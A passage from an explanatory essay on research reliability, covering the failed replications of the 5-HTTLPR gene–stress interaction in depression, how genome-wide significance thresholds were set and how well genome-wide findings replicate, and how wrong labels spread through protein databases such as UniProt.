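The meta-analyses differed mainly in which studies they counted as replications. Munafò and Risch wanted studies that closely matched the original. Karg included studies of other kinds of stress, such as hip fractures, and other outcomes, such as general distress. Eleven of Karg's studies included only people who had experienced the stress, so they couldn't compare them with people who hadn't. Duncan and Keller point out that at least one study counted as support had found the opposite of the original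 result when analysed the way the original study was.

Karg and colleagues had argued that unpublished negative studies couldn't explain their result, because there would have to be 14 of them for every published study. Duncan and Keller replied that the relevant count is of unpublished analyses, which are much easier to produce than studies. Among the studies Karg and colleagues collected, the odds that a study confirmed the original finding fell by 10% for every 100 extra participants. I think Duncan and Keller's best point is that close copies of the original study confirmed the interaction less often than loose ones did, when they should have confirmed it more often if it were real.

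### Two large tests

Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013), in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, tried to settle the dispute by fixing the definitions and statistical methods before they analysed any data. They invited groups with published or unpublished data on the question, if each group had tested at least 300 people. Every group ran the same computer program on its own data.

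*Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues, 2018) reported the results from 31 datasets covering 38,802 people of European ancestry. Stress clearly raised the risk of depression, and women had a higher risk than men, so the data were good enough to show known effects, but the interaction did not appear. A few of the many analyses had p-values below 0.05, but they pointed in both directions. In the two that looked most favourable to the interaction, with only 583 and 1,142 people, stress seemed to protect against depression, which suggests something was wrong with those results.

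| Meta-analysis | Studies or datasets | People | Interaction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò and colleagues, 2009 | 5 | 2,999 | No |
| Risch and colleagues, 2009 | 10 | 14,250 | No |
| Karg and colleagues, 2011 | 56 | 40,749 | Yes |
| Sharpley and colleagues, 2014 | 81 | 54,996 | Yes |
| Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018 | 31 | 38,802 | No |

A small interaction could still exist. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of earlier reviews, gives the main result for childhood maltreatment as an odds ratio of 1.05 (uncertainty range 0.91 to 1.21), where 1 would mean no interaction. It also lists another 2018 meta-analysis, in which Bleys and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found an interaction, with an odds ratio of 1.18. If the two figures are comparable, the null result can't quite exclude the positive one. Some groups that Culverhouse invited also declined to take part. Culverhouse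 and colleagues concluded only that any interaction must be modest and limited to particular situations.

Border and colleagues looked beyond 5-HTTLPR, searching the literature for genes that at least ten papers had studied in connection with depression. They found 18, and for 16 of these, most of the research had focused on a single variant. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and from an international psychiatric genetics consortium. Each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They examined eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and several kinds of stress, including childhood abuse, recent trauma and poverty.

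To give the old hypotheses a good chance, they set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003. This corrects for testing 16 variants but not for the many ways they tested each one. Studies that scan the whole genome use a threshold tens of thousands of times stricter.

Only one variant passed the threshold, in COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and related chemicals. Each copy of one version was associated with a 1.7% lower score for current depression. A study would need more than 100,000 people to detect an effect this small reliably. With about eight tests for each of 16 variants, chance would produce 0.4 results this strong on average, so one is not surprising. Border and colleagues also ran 32 interaction tests on each variant. One or two of these 512 tests should have passed the threshold by chance, but none did.

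They then tested each gene as a whole, using all the common variants in it. DRD2, which codes for a dopamine receptor, stood out for its strong link with depression in the consortium data (p = 0.0000005), but it had no significant link with any measure in the UK Biobank. The two datasets seem to have captured much the same condition, since the genetic influences on depression overlapped heavily between them. Border and colleagues couldn't explain the mismatch and left open the possibility that DRD2 matters.

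As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than the rest of the genome. This comparison almost directly measures how well theory had guided the field's choice of genes. Researchers had good biological reasons for their choices, but they might have done as well picking at random.

The study also had limits. The UK Biobank hadn't measured 5-HTTLPR, so Border and colleagues inferred it from nearby DNA, using a method that was right at least about 92% of the time. Even their samples were too small to detect many real effects. Of the 16 variants with the strongest support from an earlier genome-wide study, only three passed the threshold in the UK Biobank, about as many as Border and colleagues expected given the low power. So some of the candidate variants could have tiny effects, but the original studies were too small to detect them reliably. The strongest variant in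 the genome-wide study raises the odds of depression by 4.4%, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the median sample in Duncan and Keller's review.

### How defenders responded

Caspi and other defenders argued that small studies often measure stress better. A small team can interview people carefully and follow them over time, while a large survey may rely on a short questionnaire about events from years ago. Bad measurement hides real effects, so a large study might miss them.

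Border and colleagues used a simulation to test whether their much larger sample would reveal a real effect despite bad data. They chose an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect half the time. Even when they replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma with coin tosses, their chance of detecting the effect was close to 100%. Their real data also showed that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by 66%, which would be hard to explain if the measures were nearly useless.

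The simulation deals with random errors, but errors in remembering stress may not be random. People who are depressed may recall more bad events, which would link reported stress to depression even if the questionnaire were poor. Culverhouse and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analysing studies that had followed people over time and recorded whether the stress came first. That analysis didn't show the interaction either. Another New Zealand cohort study, with nearly the same size and methods as the original, also failed to find it. Together these results make poor measurement an unlikely explanation.

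Some defenders think the effect appears only under particular kinds of stress. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) pooled 22 studies with 27,383 people and found an interaction with chronic stress (an odds ratio of 1.43) but none with short-term stress (1.01). This could be right, and nobody has ruled out every version. Culverhouse and colleagues list several kinds of stress they couldn't test, including financial stress and emotional abuse. But childhood maltreatment often goes on for years, and neither of the large tests found an interaction with it. A pattern found by dividing published studies into groups also needs to be tested on new data, because there are so many ways to divide them.

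*Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter replying to Duncan and Keller, suggests that researchers had misunderstood what these genes do. The short version may make people more sensitive to good environments as well as bad ones, so a study that measures only hardship could miss the effect. The letter cites a study of hurricane survivors in which those with the short version were especially likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder if they had little social support, but not if they had plenty. Researchers who ignored support might have found no effect.

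If this version is right, people with the short variant should also benefit more from treatment, which researchers can test in an experiment. *5-HTTLPR does not moderate the effect of attention bias modification for depression* (Bø, Jonassen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered trial with genetic data on 263 people who had a history of depression. Half received computer training meant to shift their attention away from negative faces, and half received a sham version. The variant made no difference to the training's effect on depression, anxiety or attention, although an earlier study less than half as large had reported that it did. The trial could only have detected a medium-sized or larger difference, so a small one remains possible.

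*Highs and lows* (2020) defends studying 5-HTTLPR in relation to more basic traits than depression, such as how strongly people react to daily events. It argues that depression is too varied to be a good test and that genes should have larger effects on basic traits. A null result for depression doesn't settle every other question about the variant, but Border and colleagues included measures of severity as well as diagnoses, and the lowest p-value for any direct effect of 5-HTTLPR was 0.138. Studies of more basic traits would also need large samples and plans fixed in advance, or they could produce more false findings.

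### How long the correction took

Caspi and colleagues' paper came out on 18 July 2003, and Border and colleagues' paper followed fifteen years and ten months later, in May 2019. Warnings came much sooner, with the first two negative meta-analyses after six years and Duncan and Keller's review after eight. Culverhouse's project alone took more than four years from published plan to published result.

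Checking was slow partly because it took much more data than making a claim. Anyone with a few hundred participants and a genetic test could add another finding, but Culverhouse and colleagues needed 112 times as many people as the median study, and the cooperation of dozens of research groups. Border and colleagues depended on the UK Biobank, which only began recruiting adult volunteers in 2006.

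Other work built on the claims in the meantime. Slate Star Codex's essay *5-HTTLPR* (2019) describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies that concluded the variant affects how well SSRIs work. A cost-effectiveness analysis then supported testing patients for the variant before treatment.

A panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric conditions and behaviour in favour of large studies that don't choose genes in advance. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* (2026) still considers it reasonable to test specific genes in research on drug response, but distinguishes this from the early studies, which had little prior evidence behind them. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) warns that many of the older findings are unlikely to hold up.

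Researchers still publish small candidate-gene studies. Gizzi, Fiorani and colleagues (2025), in *Depression in Adolescence*, tested 150 Italian teenagers for two variants in a serotonin receptor gene, one of which was among the 16 that Border and colleagues had examined. The main comparison for that variant was not significant (p = 0.06), but two of three further ways of grouping the teenagers gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.02. Only 13 teenagers had severe symptoms. The paper, which doesn't cite Border and colleagues, concludes that the study "confirms" one version of the variant as a risk factor and suggests preventive work with teenagers who carry it.

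In the same year, *The C/C Genotype of the C-1019G (rs6295) Polymorphism* linked a variant in another serotonin receptor gene to depressive symptoms in rural Mexico. *Japanese Cohort Study Identifies an Association Between the Serotonin Transporter–Linked Polymorphic Region* (Okada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reported a link between 5-HTTLPR and suicide. The large tests of depression don't directly refute a claim about suicide, but that claim starts with the same low prior odds of being true. A few examples can't show how common such papers still are.

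Several of the researchers behind the 2025 treatment trial later published a positive result. *Serotonin transporter polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) is associated with post-awakening cortisol measures* (Jonassen, Øverli and colleagues, 2026) compared levels of the stress hormone cortisol in 108 people with past depression, divided into three groups by genotype, and 59 healthy people whose genes the researchers hadn't tested. They had not preregistered the analysis and described it as exploratory. One of the four main comparisons between groups was significant (p = 0.042). That test compared all four groups at once, so it doesn't show that the three genotypes differed from one another, and the difference could come from having had depression.

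## Genome-wide association studies

From about 2005, many geneticists stopped choosing genes in advance. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, across all the chromosomes, for association with one trait. For a disease, researchers compare how common each variant is among people with and without the disease. For a measurement such as blood pressure, they check whether people with more copies of a variant have higher or lower readings.

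The prior odds that a tested association is real are far lower in genome-wide studies than in candidate-gene research. Duncan and Keller estimated that 0.3% to 3% of candidate-gene hypotheses about direct links were true. In a genome-wide study, perhaps one in 100,000 regions of the genome has an effect large enough to detect. Yet the findings have mostly held up, because geneticists tightened the significance threshold by much more than the prior odds fell. In *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era*, Pulit, Leusink and colleagues (2014) counted seven established associations at the end of 2006, another 637 by 2008 and more than 6,000 by 2014. They judged most of them robust.

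### Deriving the thresholds

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium brought together more than 50 British research groups. In 2007 it published a comparison of about 2,000 people with each of seven common diseases and a shared group of about 3,000 others. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, explain how the consortium chose its threshold. As in Ioannidis's formula without bias, the odds that a positive result is true are

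**prior odds × power / alpha**

The consortium assumed that the genome has about a million independent regions and that ten of them contain a gene with a detectable effect on a given disease. That makes the prior odds about 1 in 100,000. It assumed an average power of 0.5 and wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported association was real. Solving for alpha gives

**alpha = (1/100,000 × 0.5) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷**

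or one in two million. On these assumptions, a study finds five of the ten real regions and, on average, half a false one, so about 9% of its findings are false. With an alpha of 0.05, it would report about 50,000 false ones. The prior odds were a guess, and the consortium accepted that they could be wrong by a factor of ten or so in either direction. If only one region in a million mattered, half of the findings would be false at the same threshold.

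Geneticists now use a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is based on the number of tests. If none of the variants in a study has any effect, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold. Dividing 0.05 by a million tests gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study to about 5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction.

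A million is not obviously the right number of tests to correct for. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together and tests of them partly repeat each other. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace the figure to a 1996 proposal that assumed 100,000 genes, five variants in each, and a separate test for both versions of every variant. Those assumptions are obsolete, but later estimates are close to the same total. The HapMap project, which catalogued common human variants, found about 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, which makes 900,000 for the whole genome and gives a threshold of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

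Dudbridge and Gusnanto made their own estimate using the consortium's comparison group. They split these people at random into pretend patients and pretend controls, so any association they found had to be due to chance. They repeated the split 10,000 times, each time testing every variant and recording the lowest p-values. After extrapolating to complete coverage of the genome, they estimated about 690,000 independent tests and a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

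The stricter threshold makes findings more reliable but misses more real effects. A study with a 50% chance of detecting an effect at 5 × 10⁻⁷ has about a 34% chance at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Under the consortium's assumptions, it would find 3.4 real regions instead of five, while the share of its findings that were false would fall from 9% to about 1.5%. In *What should the genome-wide significance threshold be?*, Panagiotou and Ioannidis followed up associations that had narrowly missed the stricter threshold, with p-values of up to 1 × 10⁻⁷. They concluded that many, though not all, were probably real, and suggested that the field might relax the threshold.

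The consortium's looser threshold seems to have worked well too. Its main analysis reported 21 associations, and Bayarri and colleagues write that other researchers have replicated virtually all of them. Dudbridge and Gusnanto think it helped that the consortium followed up only regions where several neighbouring variants pointed to the same association. An error in measuring a single variant would rarely produce that pattern.

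### Larger samples and complete results

The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold is a million times stricter than 0.05, but detecting the same effect with 80% power takes only about five times as many people. Studies needed large samples mostly because the effects were so small. Even with about 5,000 people per disease, the consortium's study had only 43% power to detect a common variant that raised risk by 30%.

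No single research group could easily recruit enough patients, so groups pooled theirs. New technology made this possible. *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* describes how researchers had once measured each variant separately, at great expense, and could cover only a few thousand. Commercial chips then let them measure hundreds of thousands at once, and the consortium's chip covered 500,568.

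A stricter threshold would not have been enough if researchers had kept reporting results selectively. If u, the bias term in Ioannidis's formula, were 0.1, a study of 500,000 variants would report about 50,000 false associations for each disease, however small alpha was. The consortium's main analysis reported 21 associations for all seven diseases combined, so this bias must have been close to zero. Its researchers ran the same standard tests on every variant, which left them much less freedom to search for an analysis that produced a positive result.

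But a strict threshold can't protect against faulty measurements. Pulit and colleagues describe a study of long-lived people that used two chips and failed to correct for the differences between them, so some of its associations reflected the chips instead of longevity. Other geneticists noticed the problem only after publication, and the paper was later retracted.

### What counts as a replication

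Two US research institutes, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a group to settle what should count as confirming a genetic association. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, proposed criteria that include the following:

- The new study uses independent data and enough people to tell the claimed effect from no effect.
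- It examines the same trait, or a very similar one, in a similar population.
- It tests the same variant, or one that almost always occurs with it.
- It finds an effect of similar size in the same direction, using the original statistical model first.

Many of the studies that Karg and colleagues counted in favour of 5-HTTLPR would not have qualified. The working group gave another example, DTNBP1, a gene that several teams had linked to schizophrenia. Later studies seemed to confirm the link, but they implicated different versions of the gene, so it was unclear whether they supported each other.

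The group thought first reports could be published without replication if the researchers stressed that their results were preliminary, and it considered these reports most valuable when they came with the complete results. In practice the field became stricter, and by 2014, according to Pulit and colleagues, replication in independent samples was a standard condition for publishing a new association.

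The working group also asked researchers to disclose every known attempt to replicate a finding, including failed attempts and those by other people. It encouraged the journal that published a finding to publish good follow-up studies within about three to nine months. For data, it pointed to dbGaP, a new public archive that many studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health would use. Anyone would be able to see the summary results, and researchers could apply for data on individuals.

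In *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008) argued that even a replicated association may well be false. In one of their examples, an association confirmed by three of four follow-up studies has only a 31% chance of being real. But their figures imply a significance threshold of 0.05 at every stage, including the first search through 500,000 variants. With a first threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and their other assumptions unchanged, the odds would be about 700 to 1 in favour of the association before any replication.

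### The test in UK Biobank

O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, checked how often genome-wide significant findings replicated. They selected nine traits that researchers had studied twice, first without any UK Biobank data and then using only UK Biobank data. In the earlier studies, 6,289 variants had passed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. Of these, 5,343 (85%) replicated, meaning that they passed the same threshold in the UK Biobank with an effect in the same direction.

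| Trait | Variants in earlier study | Replicated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 549 | 547 | over 99% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 110 | 107 | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1,835 | 1,756 | 96% |
| Hip circumference | 1,083 | 1,043 | 96% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 87 | 83 | 95% |
| Waist circumference | 937 | 827 | 88% |
| Coronary artery disease | 159 | 149 | 94% |
| Asthma | 889 | 494 | 56% |
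| Eczema | 640 | 337 | 53% |

Among the six traits measured on a scale, 94.8% of variants replicated, compared with 58.1% among the three yes-or-no traits. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that diagnoses are harder to establish precisely than measurements, partly because the UK Biobank takes them from medical records that contain errors. Their example of a broad diagnosis is coronary artery disease, which often covers both angina and heart attacks. But 94% of its variants replicated, and the low average comes entirely from asthma and eczema. Three diseases are too few to show that yes-or-no traits are less reliable in general.

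The 6,289 variants also represent fewer than 6,289 separate discoveries. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis describe no step for merging neighbouring variants that usually occur together, so a single region could add many successes or failures to the count.

### Why real associations fail to replicate

A failure to replicate at 5 × 10⁻⁸ is weak evidence that an association is false. Suppose a variant only just passes this threshold in one study, and a second study of the same size uses the same threshold. Even if the first estimate of the effect was exactly right, the variant has only a 50% chance of passing again. If the real effect is a fifth smaller than the estimate, the chance falls to about 14%. With a threshold of 0.05 in the second study, the chance of detecting this smaller effect would be about 99%.

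First estimates of a variant's effect tend to be too large, as in other low-powered research. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Among variants that replicated in the UK Biobank, effects on yes-or-no traits were 18% smaller than in the earlier studies, although effects on measured traits were 12% larger. Variants that had only just passed the threshold in the earlier studies replicated 72% of the time, compared with 94% for those with the lowest p-values. When O'Sullivan and Ioannidis used a more lenient threshold for the second study, the replication rate rose for every trait, and it rose most for the yes-or-no ones. This suggests that low power caused many of the failures.

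Liu and colleagues show how a study can easily find a real association that the next study misses. Suppose 20 variants each account for 1% of the variation in a trait. A study of 4,000 people might have only a 10% chance of detecting any particular variant, but an 88% chance of detecting at least one. A second study of the same size would have about a 49% chance of confirming the variant found in the first, even at a more lenient significance threshold of 10⁻⁴. A textbook chapter, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, therefore recommends that replication samples be larger than the original ones.

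Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested whether low power and inflated estimates could explain why findings had failed to replicate. They found 332 papers on measured traits that reported attempts to replicate their own findings, but only 100 met their requirements, which included reporting enough data to correct the estimates. Those 100 papers reported attempts to replicate 1,652 associations, of which 793 (48%) succeeded at a significance threshold of 0.05. The original estimates implied 1,498 successes. Correcting them for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888, which was much closer to the actual result but still too high.

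Some papers overstated the size of their replication samples by giving the total number of people, even though some variants had been measured in only part of the sample. In others, the people in the replication sample differed in ancestry from those in the original study, and may not have had the same combinations of neighbouring variants. Palmer and Pe'er examined the 39 papers with neither problem. Using the corrected estimates, they predicted that 458 of the 707 associations in these papers would replicate, and 457 did.

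If many of the 707 associations had been false, far fewer should have replicated than predicted. So although about a third failed to replicate, nearly all 707 may still be real. The 39 papers might not be typical, since researchers who report their sample sizes carefully may be careful in other ways too.

### What a replicated association leaves open

An association can replicate every time even if the variant does not affect the trait. Suppose heart disease is more common in the north of a country because more people smoke there, and a harmless variant happens to be more common there too. A study that does not account for where people's ancestors lived will link the variant to heart disease. A second study in the same country will probably find the same link, and a larger one will find it with an even lower p-value. Geneticists call this error population stratification.

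The Wellcome Trust consortium found 13 parts of the genome where variant frequencies differed sharply between regions of Britain, including the gene that lets adults digest milk, but judged that such differences had little effect on its results overall. Researchers now routinely adjust for ancestry, but Liu and colleagues warn that each method of adjustment has weaknesses. Small errors that remain after adjustment matter more as samples grow, because a larger study can detect smaller biases as well as smaller effects.

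Even after a good adjustment for ancestry, a statistical association doesn't establish which variant has a biological effect or what that effect is. In *Statistical and Structural Replication*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer discusses an early study of height that adjusted for ancestry, found a few significant variants and concluded that they probably reflected "true biological effects". He objects that the researchers never explained the phrase. More than 80% of associated variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, so they don't change any protein. And because neighbouring variants occur together, an association usually identifies a stretch of DNA, not the variant or gene responsible.

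Research on depression illustrates the field's statistical progress. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), a working group of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium combined data from 29 countries on 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without it. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome, 293 of which were new.

To reach this size, the group accepted rough measures of depression. Clinical assessments and interviews contributed only 4% of the effective sample, and the rest came from health records, questionnaires and self-reported diagnoses. The different measures still shared most of their genetic influences, and only one of the 570 regions found in people of European ancestry gave clearly different results depending on the measure. This is some evidence against the argument, made by defenders of candidate-gene studies,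 that poor measurement hides real effects.

The working group knows much less about what these variants do. It found strong evidence of a causal role for only 24 specific variants. It linked 308 genes to depression with what it calls high confidence, but the genes mostly differed from one method to another, and only 15 turned up in several. It describes the biological mechanisms of depression as "largely unidentified". A score that adds up the effects of variants across the genome accounts for up to 5.8% of the variation in people's underlying risk.

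DRD2, the dopamine receptor gene whose link to depression Border and colleagues couldn't settle, had the strongest association with depression of the 18,737 genes in one of the 2025 analyses. If researchers had picked the 18 popular candidate genes at random, the chance of including the top gene would have been about one in a thousand, so they may have been right about this one. But another method, which scores genes by what biologists already know about them, gave DRD2 a score of 0.399 and its neighbour NCAM1 a score of 0.402. The statistical association is almost certainly real, but it could be due to either gene.

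Working out which gene is responsible for an association, and how, takes laboratory experiments, which researchers can't speed up just by adding people to a database. The 2007 working group wrote that a replicated association was only the beginning of a costly search for the cause. Geneticists have largely solved the problem of checking whether associations are real, but they now find them much faster than laboratories can explain them.

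### Why geneticists could make these changes

It helped that geneticists could count their tests, because a chip measures a known set of variants. Anyone can see roughly how many hypotheses a study tested and correct for them. Nobody could do this for candidate-gene research, where most tests may have gone unreported. Geneticists can still try several definitions of a disease, and the working group advised caution when a result appears only for an unusual definition.

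Standard chips also made data from different laboratories easy to combine, because a genetic variant is the same in every laboratory, whereas psychologists who pool experiments have to decide whether they measured the same thing. Testing each additional person cost relatively little, so researchers could realistically address low statistical power by using larger samples.

Funders helped by paying for work that single laboratories could not do, supporting data archives, and setting terms for access. Dudbridge and Gusnanto could calculate their threshold because the consortium had released its data, and O'Sullivan and Ioannidis relied on a public database of results. But sharing was far from complete. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis were surprised to find only nine suitable traits, and most of the papers Palmer and Pe'er found did not report enough for them to check.

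Some of the old problems returned when geneticists began sequencing DNA to find rare variants, which the chips mostly miss. Pulit and colleagues found that these studies had no agreed standards yet and were usually far too small. One linked a gene to anorexia with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is not significant for a search across all genes. The researchers cited seven further results as support, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.045, but did not correct for the number of tests. Another study found 25 new mutations in 47 people with a fatal nerve disease, about as many as expected in healthy people. The researchers singled out a gene that was mutated in only one patient and used animal experiments to argue that it contributes to the disease.

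## Errors copied through genome and protein databases

Nobody has tested most of the claims in protein databases. A database entry gives the sequence of amino acids in a protein and usually an annotation, a label for what the protein does. In most cases, software copied the label from the entry for a similar protein. If that entry's label is wrong, the copy is probably wrong too, and so are any later copies made from it.

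UniProt (2026), a public catalogue of proteins, held 203,130,941 entries in January 2026. Curators had reviewed 574,627 of them (0.28%), which make up the Swiss-Prot section. Software labels the rest, which make up the TrEMBL section. Swiss-Prot had grown by 1,446 entries by November (Expasy, *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics*, 2026). At that pace, reviewing the remaining entries would take more than 100,000 years. The overall total isn't comparable with earlier years' totals, because UniProt (2025) decided to keep mainly proteins from selected reference species, starting in 2026.

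A reviewed label may still have been copied from another protein. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 70% of reviewed proteins had labels based on their similarity to a protein with a known function.

### How software labels a new protein

When researchers sequence a genome, software picks out the stretches that look like genes and translates each one into an amino acid sequence. It then searches the databases for similar proteins, or compares the sequence with statistical profiles of known protein families. If it finds a close enough match, it copies the match's label to the new sequence. The new entry joins the database, where software can copy its label to later entries.

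Copying a label from a similar protein works much better than guessing, because similar proteins often do the same job. But Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, point out that it assumes the existing label is correct and the software can tell which proteins are similar enough to share it. A surface protein of the Nipah virus shows how the second assumption can fail. The protein isn't an enzyme, but it closely resembles a group of viral enzymes in both sequence and shape, and Swiss-Prot listed it as one until 2008. Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues (2014), in *ENZYMAP*, found that another major database still classified it as an enzyme when they wrote.

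Copying is usually hard to detect because a copied label looks the same as an original one. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries in which a typing error made the copying visible: their descriptions had "Putaitve" instead of "Putative".

### One wrong label over twenty years

Many organisms break down a molecule called ureidoglycolate to release its nitrogen. One enzyme releases the nitrogen as urea, and a different one releases it as ammonia. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced how the databases came to confuse them:

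- In 1991, researchers published the sequence of a yeast protein that releases urea. They called it "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", the name earlier papers had used, and didn't state which reaction it carries out.
- In 1992, the Enzyme Commission, which classifies enzymes by their reactions, made the same name official for the enzyme that releases ammonia.
- In 1993, Swiss-Prot curators added the yeast protein. They seem to have gone by the name, and assigned it the ammonia reaction. Software then copied this label to thousands of related genes.
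- By 2000, Swiss-Prot had the same wrong reaction for the matching protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. The experiments on that protein had measured a product that both reactions share, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.
- Some years later, researchers worked out the shape of the *E. coli* protein. Their paper gave the reaction listed in the databases, and database curators then used the paper as evidence for the label.

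Percudani and colleagues tested the *E. coli* protein and found that it produced no ammonia until they added a second enzyme, which breaks down urea. By then the error had lasted about 20 years and 90 releases of Swiss-Prot, even though several papers had described the reaction correctly and one had demonstrated it by experiment. The error had also affected a study of a fungus that causes a life-threatening lung disease, in which researchers interpreted their results on the assumption that the fungus's version of the enzyme makes ammonia.

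People made the first mistake, in the most carefully curated database, so careful review didn't prevent this. The later paper had taken the reaction from the databases, so it wasn't the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

### Why a growing database can get worse

In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues published a mathematical model of how copied errors spread. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the model to databases with several levels of quality. The model treats labelling as probabilistic. A copied label can be wrong because the original was wrong, or because the original was right for its own protein but not for the new one.

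A simplified version shows what follows. Suppose a database starts with only correct labels, and each new protein gets its label from an existing entry chosen at random. A correct label has a probability *e* of not fitting the new protein, and a wrong label stays wrong when software copies it. If *c* is the share of entries that are correct, a new entry is correct with probability c × (1 − e), which is always a little lower than the share already in the database. As the database grows, the correct share therefore falls, and is approximately

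**c = (current size / starting size)^(−e)**

| Growth of the database | Wrong labels if e is 5% | Wrong labels if e is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 21% |
| 100 times | 21% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 50% |

The share of wrong labels rises because software copies labels that were themselves copied. If it copied only from the original tested proteins, the share would never exceed *e*, however large the database became. Unlike in most research, growth alone raises the share of false findings here, because new findings are derived from old ones.

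Real software looks for the closest match instead of choosing at random. This should make new errors rarer, but it also tends to spread wrong labels among closely related proteins, so some protein families could be almost entirely mislabeled while others are fine.

### How many labels are wrong

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the error rate for 37 families of enzymes that researchers had already studied in detail. The families belong to six superfamilies. Members of a superfamily share an ancestor and some of their chemistry, but each family within it carries out a different reaction. Schnoes and colleagues collected 7,255 sequences whose labels placed them in one of the 37 families, and asked four questions about each:

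1. Does it match the known sequence patterns of the superfamily?
2. Does it match those of the particular family?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Does it score high enough against a hand-checked statistical model of the family?

They counted a label as wrong if the sequence failed at any step. The test seems to have been accurate. Published experiments contradicted its result for only 6 of the 1,155 labels it marked as wrong, and it was correct for 26 of 27 proteins that other researchers characterised later.

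In the three databases that relied mainly on software, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the superfamilies. For 10 of the 37 families, the error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database. Rates also varied widely within a superfamily, as one would expect if errors spread among close relatives. In GenBank NR, one of the three, the share of wrong labels was 0% for one family and 90% for another in the same superfamily. The error rate in Swiss-Prot was close to zero for most families, but Silveira and colleagues put it at about 70% for one enzyme, adenosine deaminase.

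About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence supported. Often a sequence clearly belonged to the superfamily, but nothing showed that it carried out the particular reaction in its label. Schnoes and colleagues recommend giving such a protein only the general label. Far fewer proteins would then have a specific function listed, which would make the databases less useful to researchers who want clues about what a new gene might do.

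Almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 had wrong labels, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. Copying could produce a rise like this. In the simplified model, if one copy in ten introduces an error, 40% of new entries are wrong once the database has grown about 58-fold. Schnoes and colleagues also found mislabelled proteins that were followed in later years by similar proteins with the same wrong label. In one case, 11 close relatives of a mislabelled protein shared its label. But the records don't show where each label came from, so the researchers couldn't prove that copying was the cause. Errors may instead have increased because later projects sequenced proteins less like any that had been studied. However, families with more varied sequences didn't have more errors, which is some evidence against this explanation.

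Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, conducted laboratory tests of labels in one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. The BRENDA database had 1,058 distinct sequences in this class. Only 17 were supported by experimental evidence or expert review, and 14 of those came from organisms such as plants and animals, although more than 90% of the class was bacterial.

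The researchers selected 122 sequences from across the class and made the proteins in bacteria, but only 65 dissolved and could be tested. Of these, 24 had the section of protein typical of the class, and 14 of the 24 worked as labelled. The other 41 lacked that section. Six of them acted on only one of the six test chemicals, unlike known members of the class, and 29 did nothing or gave inconsistent results. Further experiments identified four other functions among the mislabelled proteins.

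Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the class is probably mislabelled. That figure is the share of all 1,058 sequences that lack the typical section, not the failure rate in their experiment. They inferred that these sequences are mislabelled from the proteins they tested and from how little the sequences resemble known members. Some of the tested proteins may have been inactive only because they folded badly in the laboratory.

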